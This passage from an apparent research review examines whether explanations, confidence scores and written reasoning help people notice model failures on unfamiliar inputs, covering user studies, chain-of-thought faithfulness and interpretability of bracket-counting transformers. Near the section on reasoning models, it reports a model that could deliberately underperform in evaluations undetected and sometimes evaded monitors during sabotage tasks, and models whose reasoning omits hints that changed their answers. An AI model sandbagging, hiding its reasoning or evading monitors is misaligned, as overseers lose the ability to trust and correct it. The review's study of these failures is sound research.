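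The other reason is that a screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment, so that they never notice its odd layout. Anyone who has to estimate the price first must look at the apartment.

The fourth experiment tested the second explanation with 800 new participants. The researchers removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. They also told half the participants, in red text, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked them to take this into account. The unusual apartments were the earlier one with three bathrooms and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

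As before, among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula corrected both mistakes less. This time they had no guess of the model's prediction on the screen, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. People who got the message corrected the model more, and the difference between those with and without the formula disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, a difference about half as large remained, but it was not statistically significant.

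The message served as an out-of-distribution detector, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to give such warnings. A real detector would probably help less. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, so their warnings were always right, and they also told people what to look at. Li, Lu and colleagues found that real detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula, although these experiments are often cited against transparent models. They noticed the large value it gave each bathroom and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They say this would have been harder if they could not see the model's workings. The formula helped experts foresee a failure but made it slightly harder for lay people to notice that failure in a single case. The researchers suggest asking people for their own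 estimate first and hiding the formula until someone wants to see it.

The amount of information may also matter. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, participants who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms, but doctors who used it every day might learn to read it in a way that online workers could not after ten practice apartments.

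### Defendants younger than those in the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on many more unusual cases than the apartment experiments had. They argued that earlier experiments had favoured the model by taking test cases from the same population as its training data, and that people might contribute more on cases too unfamiliar for the model to handle well.

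The experiments used three datasets. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained each model on only part of the range of one feature. They trained the pretrial model on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore out-of-distribution. They chose the cut-offs that reduced the model's accuracy most, so these shifts may be harsher than many real ones.

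The accuracy of people and models working separately was as follows.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each task had 1,296 participants, divided into six groups. Every participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help. The other five saw explanations during a short training phase, and three of those five also saw predictions and explanations while making their decisions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the first two tasks.

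The simpler, static explanation used colour to show which features counted for or against the prediction. In the interactive version, participants could change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. The models were linear, so the explanations could be accurate, avoiding the doubts about faithfulness that affect heat maps for neural networks.

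On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model alone. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, people with help roughly matched the model on unfamiliar defendants, but no group was significantly better. The model's accuracy had fallen to 55% on these defendants, so matching it did not require high accuracy. On unfamiliar short biographies, every group was still less accurate than the model.

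Compared with static explanations, interactive ones did not make people more accurate or less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, overreliance was highest among people who had interactive explanations throughout. Yet in the two tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations were more likely to call the model's help useful. Sessions with interactive explanations took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

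Interactive explanations may also have strengthened people's existing beliefs. After the pretrial task, participants who had used them were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name earlier convictions. Earlier convictions were among the three features most closely related to the outcome, while age and type of offence were not. In the reoffending task, participants who had used interactive explanations named race and sex more often.

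Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study suggest why explanations can mislead. Participants often rejected a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One asked why the pretrial model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. Liu and colleagues think the pattern might be real, because defendants facing serious consequences may be more careful.

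A surprising but true pattern can look just like a shortcut, which weakens Ribeiro and colleagues' argument that people can use their own knowledge to recognise a bad reason for a prediction. People are only a little better than chance at predicting reoffending, so their objections to an explanation may be wrong about as often as the model is.

The study does not show how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw predictions without them. In the professions task, groups that had help while deciding were more accurate than those without it, but the predictions alone might have produced this improvement.

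### Why reliance rose in one study and agreement fell in another

Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones. In the pretrial task, they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions. The researchers took this as a sign that people could tell when the model was likely to be wrong.

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) reported the opposite. People in their experiment relied on the model more for out-of-distribution inputs, where it was less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), which discusses both studies, calls this surprising.

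Part of the conflict may come from what the studies measured. Liu and colleagues counted how often a person's answer matched the model's. In the pretrial task, agreement fell for young defendants even in the group that never saw a prediction, so the fall in that group couldn't have been a reaction to the model. In the reoffending task, the fall was significant in the group without help, but not in two of the three groups that saw predictions while deciding.

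People can agree with a model less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, yet rely on it more. In an invented example, people working alone would match the model on 70 of 100 familiar cases and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. When they see its predictions, they match it on 80 and 75. Reliance here is the share of would-be disagreements in which the prediction changed the person's answer. That share is 10 of 30 (33%) for familiar cases and 15 of 40 (38%) for unfamiliar ones.

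Another part may come from how sure people feel. In the professions task, people tended to agree with the model more often on the unfamiliar, shorter biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text leaves people unsure, so they turn to the model. If so, their uncertainty was misplaced, because people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback about a model judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. Users often have little feedback after a distribution shift, because the correct answers have not yet arrived.

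The wheat model from the first section shows how this could go wrong. A farmer can see that most of his leaves are healthy, and the model labels them healthy too. He then trusts its answer on a leaf with faint marks, which is the kind it gets wrong. His trust is based on the healthy leaves, which give him no evidence about the shortcut.

Neither account directly tests the disagreement, and the two studies used different experiments. Both accounts imply that people's reliance on a model depends on how hard a case seems and on what they would have answered without the model, so a change in reliance is weak evidence that they have noticed a shift.

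### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were online workers with no training in the task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

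The clinicians first judged two patients without help, which gave a baseline. They then judged three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had biased systematically. For example, the biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and half also saw heat maps on the radiographs.

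| Help | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it. With the biased model, clinicians who also saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Heat maps might therefore give some useful protection, but even a 7.2-point improvement would fall well short of offsetting the loss.

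This experiment comes closest to the situation that worried Caruana and colleagues, in which a doctor receives a prediction from a model that has learned the wrong pattern. It is also a harder test than reviewing a model before use, because a clinician with three biased cases has little chance to see that the same irrelevant feature keeps affecting the predictions. A reviewer could compare heat maps for a hundred patients over 80 with those for younger patients.

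### Explanations that are themselves wrong

If people use explanations to judge predictions, a bad explanation should make them more cautious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* Participants guessed people's ages from face photographs with a model's help. Some saw heat maps from an accurate model, some saw heat maps from an inaccurate one, and some saw maps unrelated to the photograph. Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but none of the heat maps significantly changed their accuracy or their trust in the model.

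The result seems to conflict with the idea that people check a model's reasons before accepting its answer. If participants had read the maps as reasons, a map unrelated to the face should have made them doubtful. They may have ignored the maps, or found a way to make sense of whatever the maps highlighted.

Incorrect explanations do more harm when people have little other information to rely on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a task that nobody could solve by recognising a familiar object. Each of their 200 participants saw a series of wandering lines. The researchers had added either a peak or a dip to each line, and a simulated classifier labelled the line by which of the two it contained. Each line also had other peaks and dips of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to find the added one.

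The researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The maps otherwise looked alike. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's label for 20 more without feedback. They then described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
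|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, the heat maps were already of little use, since guessing would give 50%. The effect of reducing overlap from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, because the confidence interval includes both no change and a loss of almost 15 points. Even with perfectly correct maps, many participants remained close to chance, while others predicted most of the labels.

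People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they had predicted the labels, but only when the maps were fully correct. With faulty maps, people's feeling that they understood did not indicate whether they did. Under distribution shift, explanations may become less faithful, as Li, Qiao and colleagues found for animal photographs, and an operator could not rely on users to report the problem.

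Baer and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which people worked alongside a model. In one, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse afterwards, when they worked without the model.

Their own experiment tested whether people can learn from a heat map what a model responds to, a step that comes before noticing its errors. Participants had no errors to notice, because the simulated classifier never made any. Colin and colleagues had found in 2021 that heat maps helped people learn what a model responds to when the images showed wolves and huskies. The new result suggests that when the subject is unfamiliar, people need fairly accurate maps, and that accuracy alone is not enough for many of them.

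### Explanations compared with confidence scores

A confidence score takes much less effort to interpret than an explanation. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared the two in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level. Seeing the model's confidence helped them follow the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong. Feature attributions had no detectable effect of this kind. However, seeing the model's confidence did not make participants' final decisions more accurate.

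Bansal, Weld and Ribeiro, who had argued for explanations, later obtained a similar result with other researchers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The model was about as accurate as the participants, which gave each a chance to correct the other. People who saw its predictions and confidence did better than either people or the model alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

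This is a serious problem for the 2018 claim, but it does not settle what happens after a shift. As Liu and colleagues point out, experiments with decision makers had almost always used test cases from the same population as the training data. Confidence scores work best on such cases. After a shift, a model can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score, which would encourage people to accept the mistake.

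People also don't always respond to a low score. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people, including those who knew a lot about machine learning, trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information showing that the system was not confident. Four types of information about the system all increased trust in its recommendations, so telling people more about a model can make them trust it more even when the information should make them cautious.

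A score based on how unfamiliar the input is may be more useful after a shift than the model's ordinary confidence. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* describes an online study in which participants were less willing to make a medical decision when such a score was low. Like the red message about the bathrooms, the score is a warning to be careful with this case and doesn't explain the model's reasoning. Such a warning could still be combined with an explanation for people who want to know what to check.

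### Deciding beforehand when to trust a model

People could instead decide in advance when to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, people write rules for which inputs a model can handle alone. The test case was moderating online comments, which involves too many decisions for a person to check each one. A rule might let the model decide on comments containing a certain word and leave the rest to people.

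This approach uses explanations to predict when a model will fail, which the apartment formula had also helped people do. A person can compare many predictions before writing a rule, so they don't have to notice a mistake in the middle of a decision. The researchers tested the approach on two datasets, one similar to the model's training data and one not, and found that people's rules could improve on the model alone.

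The researchers expected trustworthy regions to be harder to identify on unfamiliar data, because the model's behaviour there is more likely to depend on spurious patterns. A rule for when to trust the model can also stop working when the data change. After checking their laboratory photographs, the staff of the wheat service might decide to trust the model whenever the leaf fills most of the picture. This rule would seem sound until the first farmers' photographs arrived, when it would fail because it ignores the background.

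In an experiment with 234 participants, practice at finding a model's mistakes made people rely on the model less, but it did not make their reliance more appropriate. Researchers had people debug the model before using its advice, hoping they would learn when to follow it. Seeing the model's weaknesses early may have made participants wary of its good advice too.

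## Experiments on language models that explain themselves in words

In the experiments described so far, a model produced a label or a number, and people read its formula or used a separate method to explain it. A *language model* generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can also write an explanation. Developers train *reasoning models*, a recent kind of language model, to write a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering.

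Anyone can read an explanation written in words, but it may not reflect how the model produced its answer. LIME calculates its scores from the model's responses to altered inputs, whereas a language model learns to write steps that resemble its training text or that lead to rewarded answers. Neither guarantees an accurate account of the model's computation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a language model's explanation as an argument that the answer is correct, not as a description of how the model reached it.

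The steps can still affect the answer, because the model generates each token from all the text before it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. The answers depended on the written steps much more on some tasks than on others.

The training distribution is also harder to know. The staff of the wheat service could have listed the settings where they took their photographs. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text that most developers don't publish, so a user usually can't tell whether a question is out-of-distribution. Experiments are difficult for the same reason, because researchers who see a model fail can't be sure that the question was unlike its training data.

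### Letter puzzles outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on letter puzzles. One operation, rotation, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, the shift, moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. Each puzzle gave a string of letters and usually two operations. The models learned to write the letters after the first operation, name the remaining operation, and then give the answer.

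The researchers counted a response as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right.

| Test puzzles | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| The combinations of operations used in training | 100% |
| A new combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A familiar operation combined with a new one | 0% |
| New operations only | 0% |

Changes in length did as much damage. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the puzzles, and it fell most when they inserted a meaningless token.

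The written steps usually remained fluent when the answers were wrong. One model, trained only on a rotation followed by a shift, had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then named a shift as the next operation instead of a second rotation and answered HFCU. This answer follows from the written steps, so a reader can find the error only by checking the steps against the question. Other failures were easier to see. A model trained on four-letter strings wrote only three letters as its intermediate result when given a five-letter string.

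Scoring the steps and answers separately shows how loosely they can be connected.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of rotation and shift except two shifts | Two shifts | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotation, then shift | Shift, then rotation | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, then reversal of the string | Reversal, then shift | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the written steps were right every time, so a reader could not have caught errors by checking them. Zhao and colleagues treat the second row as further evidence that the steps are unfaithful, but it also supports reading them. Rotation and shift give the same result in either order, so a model that repeats the order it learned will still answer correctly. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model had generalised perfectly, but the steps show that it did not follow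 the instructions. The third row shows what can happen when the order matters. However, readers can use the steps as a warning only if they know what the correct steps are.

Repairing a failure took very few new examples. When the researchers trained a model further, it generally learned a new combination quickly if about 1.5 in every 10,000 training examples contained it. They describe this as a patch because it does not help with the next unfamiliar combination.

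### Whether the result applies to larger models

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He thinks the ability to reason appears only in much larger models. He also argued that the puzzles require computation, not reasoning. A reasoning model considers several approaches in ordinary language and often changes direction with a word such as "wait", whereas a letter puzzle is solved by a single fixed procedure.

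Zhao and colleagues also report results that bear on the first point, though not as a reply to it. Models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters failed in similar ways. The researchers also further trained two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. Both then solved every puzzle that used familiar combinations of operations. The smaller model solved 8.5% of the puzzles that combined familiar operations in new ways, and the larger one solved 0.01%. Neither solved any puzzle with a new operation. After training on two-step puzzles, both got every one-step puzzle wrong.

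Size alone therefore does not prevent these failures, but the second objection remains. The larger models still solved letter puzzles in a fixed format, with no room to try another approach. The further training was also extensive, with about 3 million examples (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), and may have taught the models to follow a narrow format more rigidly than they otherwise would have.

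Written steps can also help a model generalise. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on symbolic puzzles and grade-school arithmetic problems. Models that learned to write their steps could solve longer chains and new combinations, which models that learned without steps could not do on the symbolic puzzles. This success depended on each step recording everything needed for the next one.

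The mathematics behind this is fairly intuitive. If a model gets 1% of single steps wrong, a task of 20 steps can fail at most 20% of the time, because the worst case is that the errors simply add up. Liang and colleagues prove a similar limit for a standard measure of prediction error:

error on the whole task ≤ C · k · Σ (error on step i),

where k is the number of tokens per step and C is a constant that does not depend on the number of steps. If the steps themselves differ from those in the training data, the limit also includes a term for the size of that difference at each step.

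The two studies may disagree because their models had different training data. The theory assumes that the training data include examples of every kind of step the model will need. Many of Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on only one to three combinations of operations, which makes it easier to learn a whole combination as a fixed pattern. If this is right, a model can handle a new question as long as each step is familiar, and a signal that the question is unfamiliar would be a false alarm.

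### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

The letter puzzles have steps that a computer can check. For most questions, researchers instead plant a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, they check the reasoning:

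disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that the hint changed).

Such a hint resembles a shortcut, but the hint is visible in the prompt, while a model learns shortcuts during training. A model that discloses most hints might still disclose few of its shortcuts.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation is no reassurance. When rewards in further training led models to use hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

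Young tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, giving 41,832 responses. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models disclosed the hint least often when it concerned consistency (35.5%) or invited them to agree with the user (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

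These rates are mostly higher than those from 2025, but models have not necessarily improved. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so part of any difference between studies may come from how the researchers decided what counts as acknowledging a hint.

Which text a person reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers changed by hints, again from 12 models, and compared the reasoning with the final response. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final responses would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases.

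According to Young, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. This is worrying for anyone who wants an early warning, because shortcuts are helpful on in-distribution data. If models treat shortcuts as DeepSeek-R1 treated hints, their reasoning will rarely mention a shortcut until it has started to cause errors.

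Reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability declined at most output lengths.

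OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Although the tests concern concealment rather than unfamiliar questions, they imply that an operator who relies on written reasoning for warnings must retest it for each new model. Outsiders would struggle to do this from published figures, because *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether reasoning is faithful.

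### What users do with explanations and sources

Most users want to know whether to believe an answer. Kim and colleagues studied this with 308 adults in the United States, who each answered eight two-choice factual questions. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers prepared the responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

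| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers surprisingly often even without an explanation, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. Explanations had a similar effect in some of the classification experiments, where they made people follow the system more whether it was right or wrong.

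If these effects stayed the same, explanations would still improve people's accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 30% of the time. The benefit would come from people following the system more, not from recognising its mistakes, so explanations would reduce people's accuracy if a severe distribution shift pushed the system's accuracy below that level.

Sources on their own, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. They give a reader information from outside the model, which even a perfect account of the model's reasoning would not do. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more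 likely to click.

Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. In such cases, 69.7% of participants agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation did not contradict itself. The difference was statistically significant, but most participants accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction.

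Contradictions appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. They were therefore a reliable warning sign but missed three quarters of the wrong answers. The evidence is weak because it comes from three questions and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. They also obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. This may produce more contradictions than ordinary mistakes do, although the researchers considered the responses similar to ordinary ones.

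### Reading the reasoning or asking again

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is a simple alternative to reading its reasoning. A user or program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses each token, and counts the matching answers. For example, nine matching answers out of ten would suggest that the question resembles the training data, while a split of four, three and three would suggest that the model may be failing to generalise. This takes more computation than a single answer, but nobody has to read or interpret anything.

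In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then returned to the same questions with follow-up prompts. Some became more confident when ChatGPT repeated its answer and less confident when it gave a different one. But they submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, and changed from a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. In the larger experiment, explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

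Repeated answers can also agree and all be wrong. Zhao and colleagues varied the randomness of their models' responses and found much the same failures on unfamiliar puzzles across a wide range of settings. They did not count how often repeated answers matched, but a model that keeps applying the combination it learned in training would probably give the same wrong answer each time. For the string HUSP, repeated answers might all be HFCU, while the written steps would reveal the unrequested shift.

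The reasoning sometimes contains a more direct warning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked information needed to solve them. Most models suggested early in their reasoning that the question might have no solution, but they declined to answer only a small proportion of these questions. A program that searched the reasoning for such doubts could warn users when the final answer does not. Its operator would need to know how often the same doubts appear when a question can be solved.

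False alarms were a serious problem when models checked reasoning for illogical steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models reviewed their own earlier reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed an illogical step, but also 40 of the 56 other questions. DeepSeek-R1 flagged both of its confirmed cases, but also 34 of the 170 others.

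None of these studies measures both signals on the same questions, so there is no good evidence that written reasoning is better at revealing unfamiliar questions than disagreement between repeated answers. Results on the letter puzzles suggest that each signal could catch failures the other misses. The puzzles would also suit a direct comparison, because researchers know exactly which ones are out-of-distribution. Researchers could set thresholds so that both signals flag the same share of the familiar puzzles that the model solves, then count how many failures on unfamiliar puzzles each signal catches.

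## Experiments that forecast behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of what it writes about itself. In several recent experiments, they inspected models on familiar inputs, predicted what the models would do on unfamiliar ones, and then checked whether they were right. A correct prediction supports Weld and Bansal's claim better than an explanation of a fault that has already been found.

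### Attention heads and ablation

Most of these experiments use *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer holds a list of activations for each token and updates this list layer by layer. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each one before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

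An attention head's weights show where it gets information, but not whether the model uses that information. Researchers test this by *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network and measuring how its outputs change. One way to ablate a head is to make all its attention weights equal, so that it no longer favours any token. If the model then makes more mistakes, it was relying on the original weights.

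### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a paper they later revised, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones, and let n be the length of the string. Two rules fit the training data:

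- The *counting rule* labels a string true if o(n) = c(n).
- The *nesting rule* also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

The string "())(" separates them.

| Position | Symbol | Opened so far | Closed so far | Nesting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | Holds |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | Holds |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | Holds |

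The string has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule labels it true. The third symbol is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match, so the nesting rule labels it false.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could label every one correctly with either rule. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. A model that followed the nesting rule would label all of these false, so each model's nesting score is the share it labelled false.

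The models had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. The researchers also varied the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their nesting scores ranged from 0% to 100%, which is a very simple case of underspecification. The counting rule accounted for all the answers of 66 models, while 28 models had nesting scores of at least 90%. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, could move the score by more than 90 percentage points.

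### What the heads predicted

Li and colleagues looked for signs of nesting in the attention weights at the end of each string, where the model gives its label. They call a symbol a violation if the nesting condition fails at that position. In the familiar string "()))", which is false under both rules, the third and fourth symbols are violations. Suppose a head gives the four symbols weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.3 separates the violations from the rest, so the head tracks violations on this string. It would also track them if they had the lower weights.

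A *hierarchical head* tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other symbols. Some of these heads always give violations more weight. Others, which the researchers call sign-matching heads, do so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise give the other symbols more weight. Most models with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type.

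One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned nesting. For the 180 deeper models, the researchers predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if it had at least one such head, and counted the prediction as right if the model's nesting score was above 50%. Precision was 0.96, so nearly all the models with a hierarchical head leaned towards nesting. Recall was 0.68, so about a third of the models that leaned towards nesting had no such head. Finding a hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, but finding none is weak evidence that it counts instead.

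Precision depends partly on how common nesting is, and with some training settings every model learned it. A harder test is to predict the behaviour of models that were not used to develop the predictor. Li and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor ranks a model that follows nesting above one that does not.

| Information used | Other models with the same settings available | Settings not seen before |
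|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone predicted best when the researchers had already tested other models trained in the same way. A developer in that position would do better to consult the earlier results than to inspect the heads. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the heads still helped.

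A random forest trained on the general statistics did slightly better than the head that a person can understand, which also challenges the case for explanations. These statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, do not refer to nesting. However, the forest had to learn from models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings the researchers already knew. Someone who understands the nesting rule could think of looking for a hierarchical head without those examples.

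### Removing a head that predicts the rule

If a hierarchical head implements the nesting rule, ablating it should push the model towards counting. Li and colleagues tested this by making the attention weights uniform within every head of a model. Models whose heads consistently favoured violations did follow the nesting rule less, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. They found the same but weaker pattern when they ablated one head at a time.

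So the sign-matching heads were evidence that a model had learned nesting, even though they interfered with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings, but do not establish which.

This finding depends on the researchers having classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A forecaster has only the familiar strings, and the heads identified from them look more like ordinary causes of the predicted behaviour.

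Ablation on familiar data would have revealed very little of this. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the effect there was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for a missing one on familiar strings but become unreliable after a shift. A developer who concluded that a head was irrelevant because ablating it didn't change held-out accuracy could be badly wrong.

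### Turning statements into questions

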